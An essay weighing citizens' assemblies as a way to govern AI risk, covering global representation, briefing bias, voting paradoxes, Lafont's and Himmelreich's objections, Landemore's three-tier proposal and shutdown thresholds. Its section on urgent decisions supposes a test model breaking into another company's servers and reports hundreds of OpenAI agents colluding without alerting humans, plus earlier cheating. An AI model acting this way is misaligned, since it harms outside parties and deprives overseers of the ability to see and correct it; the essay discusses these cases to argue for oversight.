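Few people deny that those who bear a risk should have a say in it. Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late* adds another reason to consult the public: companies build AI from the public's information. Both reasons apply across national borders. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so even a perfectly representative American panel would leave out about 96% of the people whom an AI catastrophe would threaten.

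Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) lists two options that would include people from other countries. In one, regional panels would send delegates to international summits. In the other, a lottery would fill a core global assembly, and communities anywhere could hold their own assemblies alongside it. If a global assembly allotted 1,000 seats in proportion to population, India and China would have about 175 each and Britain eight or nine. A country with fewer than eight million people would usually have one seat or none.

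A lottery cannot select people who have not been born. Organisers can ask some members to argue on their behalf, but it isn't obvious what those members should argue for. Future people would benefit from humanity avoiding extinction, but also from medicines that slowing AI development might delay. Philosophers also disagree about whether people who never come to exist lose anything. The advocates would make the rest of the assembly think about the future, but they could not report what future people want.

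Advocates of assemblies can fairly reply that the present system excludes foreigners and future generations more thoroughly, since a few American and Chinese companies and their governments make the decisions. That is a good reason to widen the membership of assemblies, but not to treat one country's ranking as the world's. A county panel on how the county uses AI can represent nearly everyone affected, but no national panel can represent everyone affected by an extinction risk.

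### What a briefed sample shows

DemocracyNext's *ai governance* calls citizens' assemblies proven methods of expressing an "informed, coherent will" on complex issues. Both adjectives need testing.

Organisers choose the information members receive, and they can steer a small group through the question, the briefing and the speakers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, suggests that AI tools for summarising discussion could make up for small samples by letting tens of thousands of people deliberate in small groups. Larger samples reduce random error but do not, on their own, prevent steering. A random panel of 100 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, compared with about one point for a sample of 10,000. If a slanted briefing moves opinion by 15 points, it does so in both, and the larger sample only makes the measurement of that slanted opinion more precise.

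A large number of participants helps organisers detect steering if they vary what people hear. One team could brief half of the 10,000 and a rival team the other half. A gap of more than about two points between the halves would suggest that the briefing mattered. With two panels of 100, the gap would have to reach about 14 points. The true thresholds are somewhat higher because people in the same discussion group influence one another. None of the exercises on AI described so far compared rival briefings in this way.

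Even well-informed members may have no coherent will as a group. Suppose 30 members fall into three groups of ten with these rankings:

| Group | Worst risk | Next | Least bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fraud | Job loss | Loss of control |
| B | Job loss | Loss of control | Fraud |
| C | Loss of control | Fraud | Job loss |

A citizens' panel can deliberate and still have no top priority. In a panel of 60, 20 members could rank fraud as the worst AI risk, followed by job loss and then loss of control. Another 20 could rank job loss worst, then loss of control, then fraud, and the last 20 could rank loss of control worst, then fraud, then job loss. Forty members would then consider fraud worse than job loss, 40 would consider job loss worse than loss of control, and 40 would consider loss of control worse than fraud. Any winner the panel announced would depend on the voting method. The Marquis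 de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century.

Majority voting produces a consistent winner if the options lie on a single scale and each member prefers options closer to their own ideal. For example, if members are choosing a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe, the limit favoured by the middle member will beat any other in a head-to-head vote. An assembly's decision is therefore easier to defend when it sets a limit than when it ranks unlike harms, but organisers have mostly asked people about unlike harms.

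### Lafont's objection

Cristina Lafont's *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) is a prominent challenge to the idea that a mini-public's judgement should bind everyone else. Suppose 35% of the public supports strict limits on AI development, and after four days of hearings 70% of an assembly does. If the government imposes the limits on the assembly's authority, most people will live under a policy they do not support. They have not heard the arguments that persuaded the members, and they cannot vote the members out. They would have to accept the decision because people who resemble them in age, sex and education changed their minds, which Lafont calls blind deference.

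With AI, this objection could easily apply to an assembly that is less worried than the public, as well as to one that is more worried. In five American polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). Briefings on the uses of AI have tended to make participants more favourable to it, so an assembly with binding powers and such a briefing could overrule a cautious majority.

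Deferring to an assembly differs from the deference people already give doctors and juries, which defenders sometimes cite in reply. A patient can check a doctor's qualifications and get a second opinion, and a criminal jury applies a law that elected legislators made. Assembly members have no special qualification because they are deliberately chosen by lot.

A better answer is to let the public vote afterwards. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) note in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* that the Irish assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion led to successful referendums, so the wider public did consent. Voters may still know far less than the assembly members did, though they can read the members' reasons first. This answer wouldn't work for a worldwide limit on AI, because nobody can hold a world referendum.

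France is an example of assemblies having to stand in for wider consent. Rentoul (2026), in *Democracy without division*, a sceptical review of Landemore's book on rule by lottery, says President Macron used assemblies unsuccessfully to get round the *gilets jaunes*, the protesters who had blocked green taxes on petrol.

Lafont's objection is much weaker where the public already has no say. Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have suggested that a global citizens' assembly could replace the appointed members of OpenAI's board or sit beside them (Democracy Without Borders describes the idea). Nobody outside the company elects that board, so an assembly would not overrule any voters. But it would govern only one company, and a competitor could ignore it.

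Lafont's argument allows an assembly to guide decisions where the public has a say, provided that officials respond to it openly and the public can reject its advice. Processes have varying degrees of power, and *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) offers a framework of "Democracy Levels" for evaluating such efforts.

### The case against "democratising AI"

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes the broader idea that more people should take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He argues that much of AI does not need democratic legitimation, and that wider participation would duplicate existing institutions and use resources in ways that create new injustices. He adds that a participating public would have its own moral blind spots. He would prefer to make the existing administrative and executive parts of government more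 democratic.

His doubt about legitimation is persuasive for ordinary products, because a company that sells an annoying chatbot does not govern anybody and its customers can leave. It is much less persuasive for a developer that exposes non-customers to some chance of death. The complaint about resources applies mainly to mass participation, since a mini-public takes up the time of only a hundred people or so and usually pays them.

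The harder objection is that an assembly would duplicate the work of existing institutions. Airlines and chemical plants also endanger bystanders, and countries control them through legislatures and regulators without holding an assembly. Austin's account of Washington in autumn 2026 suggests that AI may be different because the usual institutions were not doing this job. President Trump had threatened AI companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow development. Their leaders then signed a voluntary accord to regulate themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also setting up a safety body modelled on the one through which American brokers police themselves, but without the federal regulator that oversees the brokers' body.

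The same article also contains evidence against assemblies. It cites polls in which 57% of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation, 63% wanted a pause so that safeguards could be put in place, and 86% would support independent safety standards even if these slowed AI down. If officials ignore 86% of the public, they don't lack information about what people want. An assembly could show them which standards people would choose after studying the details, but it couldn't make them act on those choices.

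Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* argues that real democracies moderate struggles over power and resources, while the schemes that AI companies sponsor are non-binding unless the company decides otherwise. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* discusses Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's argument that once AI can replace workers, powerful people will have less incentive to invest in the population, much as rulers with oil revenue can neglect their citizens. If they are right, the public's bargaining power will shrink and a promise to consult it will be worth less each year, so anyone who wants assemblies to have legal force should seek it while governments and companies still depend on people's work.

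### Model behaviour, acceptable risk and research

The argument for letting public deliberation set priorities is sound for model behaviour but seldom urgent. Whether a chatbot should take sides on a contested question is largely a matter of values, lay people can judge examples, and a company that follows their advice gives up only its own discretion. But users can have different settings, so society often doesn't need a single answer. Tang (2026), in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, advises people to use small models for everyday tasks and to keep the freedom to switch. A collective decision matters more when a model's behaviour harms someone other than the user, such as by helping the user commit fraud.

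For **acceptable risk and pace**, the need for a collective decision is greatest, because one person cannot choose a safer world while a neighbour chooses a riskier one. The values at stake are also large and contested, since members have to compare deaths, medical progress and national power. Disputed probabilities and the absence of a body that represents everyone at risk still weaken the case for deliberation. The question put to an assembly also needs to specify which kind of AI it covers. In the Japanese television interview that SayIt summarises, Tang compared AI tools to means of transport ranging from bicycles to rockets, with translation as an example of a tool that should keep accelerating. A vote simply for "slower AI" would apply the same limit to low-risk and high-risk tools.

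The argument for letting deliberation set priorities is weakest for the choice of safety research, because that choice is largely technical. Assembly members might put fraud first, for example, although banks already spend heavily on preventing it and the next million pounds might do more good against a neglected danger. An assembly could still reasonably decide how to split a public research budget between present and catastrophic harms, as long as specialists first explain what each share could buy.

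### Landemore's three tiers

In an August 2026 essay in Noema, Landemore worries that AI may become dangerous before anyone can organise a proper global assembly. She therefore proposes three processes that run at different speeds, with the slower ones able to correct the faster ones.

| Tier | What happens | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| AI-mediated consultation | Chatbots ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and never do, and AI models draft a statement from the answers | A draft within months |
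| Online deliberation | People from around the world talk to one another, with AI facilitators, and revise the draft | Slower |
| Assemblies | Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, feed a global assembly that can ratify, amend or replace the earlier text | Several years |

If time runs out, there will at least be a draft. Landemore wants the consultation to report regional differences instead of averaging them. She suggests that Western countries might emphasise privacy, while African countries and India might emphasise development and control over their own data. She asks the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to let the consultation use their platforms, because no government has two-way contact with so many people. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, about 11% of the world's population.

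Landemore concedes that the users of a few chatbots may not represent the world and that the models summarising their answers are not neutral. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found some models more secular or more individualist than any society on Earth. As a partial remedy, she proposes having several models argue with one another and leave a record, though a few companies would still control them all. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels make a related criticism of simulations that replace real participation with an algorithm's version of citizens. Landemore's consultation would question real people, but readers would see only the models' summaries of their answers. Company-run consultations can also be accused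 of citizenwashing.

She defends the fast draft by pointing out that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected them without throwing them away. The comparison works for rules on chatbot behaviour, which a company can revise next year, but is less reassuring for a limit on catastrophic risk, because the correction might come too late.

The resulting text would have no legal force. Landemore likens it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but governments and campaigners have invoked for decades. States and companies that defied it could lose access to joint safety research or to chips and computing power. She wants the UN to convene the final assembly. Under her earlier proposal with Sorota and Tang, from 2023, the UN was also to commission a global assembly, which would draw boundaries for AI and write a bill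 of rights. Leaders in AI would help design that assembly, and so help frame a question about their own industry. Former assembly members would have reserved places in the governing body.

### An assembly to help pace frontier AI

Landemore and Tang's September essay has a narrower purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slower pace that month, and Altman had agreed, but neither their companies nor the American and Chinese governments wanted to slow down first. Landemore and Tang compare this to a stag hunt, a game based on a parable by Rousseau. The hunters catch a stag if they all cooperate, but if any one of them leaves to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, the stag escapes.

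With invented payoffs for one government, the game looks like this:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You slow down | 4 | 0 |
| You race | 3 | 3 |

If you believe your rival will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 4p to you on average and racing is worth 3, so slowing down is the better choice only if p is above 75%. A trustworthy report that raises your confidence from 60% to 80% therefore changes your best choice from racing to slowing down, without anyone forcing you. Landemore and Tang argue that this assurance requires verification and a witness whom every side finds credible. Outside evaluators with access to the companies' systems could provide the verification. The assembly, as a body independent of both companies and governments, would have to provide the credibility.

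The result depends on the 3 in the lower left corner, the payoff for racing while the rival slows down. If that payoff were 5, because the winner gains lasting dominance, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and no witness could help. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins", which Hendrix quotes, describes something close to it. Landemore and Tang reply that a lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader, is worth less than a shared slowdown. That is true if the danger is large. A government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% and one that puts it at 20% may therefore be playing different games, so the disputed probabilities matter again.

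Credibility would also be hard to establish. Lay members cannot inspect a data centre themselves, so they would have to question inspectors in public and judge the answers. Drawing members from China would probably require the Chinese government's permission, which might make American officials doubt those members' independence. Tang's own essay relies more on shared rules. It cites the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and argues that investors made managers change their refrigerants only once the treaty had set an end date.

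### An urgent decision about a dangerous model

Suppose engineers discover that a model under test has broken into another company's servers. Somebody must decide within hours whether to shut it down, whom to warn and when to restart it. The case is realistic. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, stress that the incidents of summer 2026 happened during development and testing, before the models' release. Rules that apply only at release would have missed them.

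An assembly cannot make this decision in time. The People's Panel on AI was unusually quick to organise and still took six weeks, and even Landemore's fastest tier needs months. The August forum post *What an AI Citizens Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* accepts this and separates four tasks. Assemblies are well suited to stating values, including how much risk is acceptable, but badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which requires speed and specialised knowledge and may involve information that is dangerous to share. Officials should choose the emergency response within bounds that an assembly helped set beforehand, and an assembly can later review whether they acted legitimately.

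Setting bounds beforehand can give officials a precise threshold for shutting down a model. Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous, C the loss from shutting it down needlessly, and L the loss from leaving it running if it is dangerous. Shutting it down is better when p × L > C, or p > C/L. Members who consider a missed danger a thousand times worse than a false alarm are telling officials to shut a model down at any chance above one in a thousand. During an incident, engineers estimate p and no longer have to decide how cautious the public wants them to be.

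Rules written in advance have gaps because nobody can list every way an AI system might misbehave. One sensible safeguard would be to make emergency orders lapse after 30 days unless a legislature renews them. A standing panel, already trained, would advise on the renewal and have time to hear both the company and its critics.

The later review depends on what the reviewers can see. Tang recounts that hundreds of OpenAI's agents colluded in the Hugging Face incident and none tried to alert a human. OpenAI admitted in its report that similar cheating had happened before, and this came to light only after an outsider was harmed. A reviewing assembly would therefore need records of near misses as well as disasters, and staff with the legal power to demand them. An assembly that relied on what the company chose to publish would have found nothing to review until the break-in.

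### A long-run limit on catastrophic risk

A limit on acceptable catastrophic risk gives an assembly time to deliberate. Members can also compare possible limits on a single scale, which avoids circular majorities. They still need to calculate carefully, because a small annual risk adds up over the years.

| Limit on the chance of catastrophe per year | Chance over 100 years at that limit |
|---|---|
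| 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 63% |

A panel that saw only the left column might accept a risk of 0.1% a year as negligible, but refuse the same risk stated as nearly one chance in ten over a century. The limit must also apply to all companies combined. If ten companies may each run a 0.1% risk every year, the total is about 1% a year, as in the bottom row.

The forum post cites the French Citizens' Convention on Climate as a precedent, since its members turned a long-term emissions target into concrete policies. Governments can estimate emissions in tonnes and see whether they are missing the target, but nobody can measure the annual probability of an AI catastrophe. A government could announce that it was within a limit on that probability, and no one could prove otherwise. Specialists would have to turn the limit into requirements that inspectors can check, such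 as tests a model must pass before its developer trains a larger one. Those requirements would depend on the same disputed probability estimates, so the assembly should choose the rule for combining the estimates when it chooses the limit.

The UN already has part of a structure for dividing this work. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, reports that in August 2025 the General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue, along with an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess evidence. The panel could supply the estimates and a citizens' assembly could set the limit, but states would still have to agree to enforce it.

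Any limit an assembly set would bind people who had no seat in it, so a new assembly should reconsider the limit every few years. A later assembly could relax a limit that was too strict but might never get the chance to tighten one that was too loose, which is a reason to start with a strict limit despite the drawbacks of delay.
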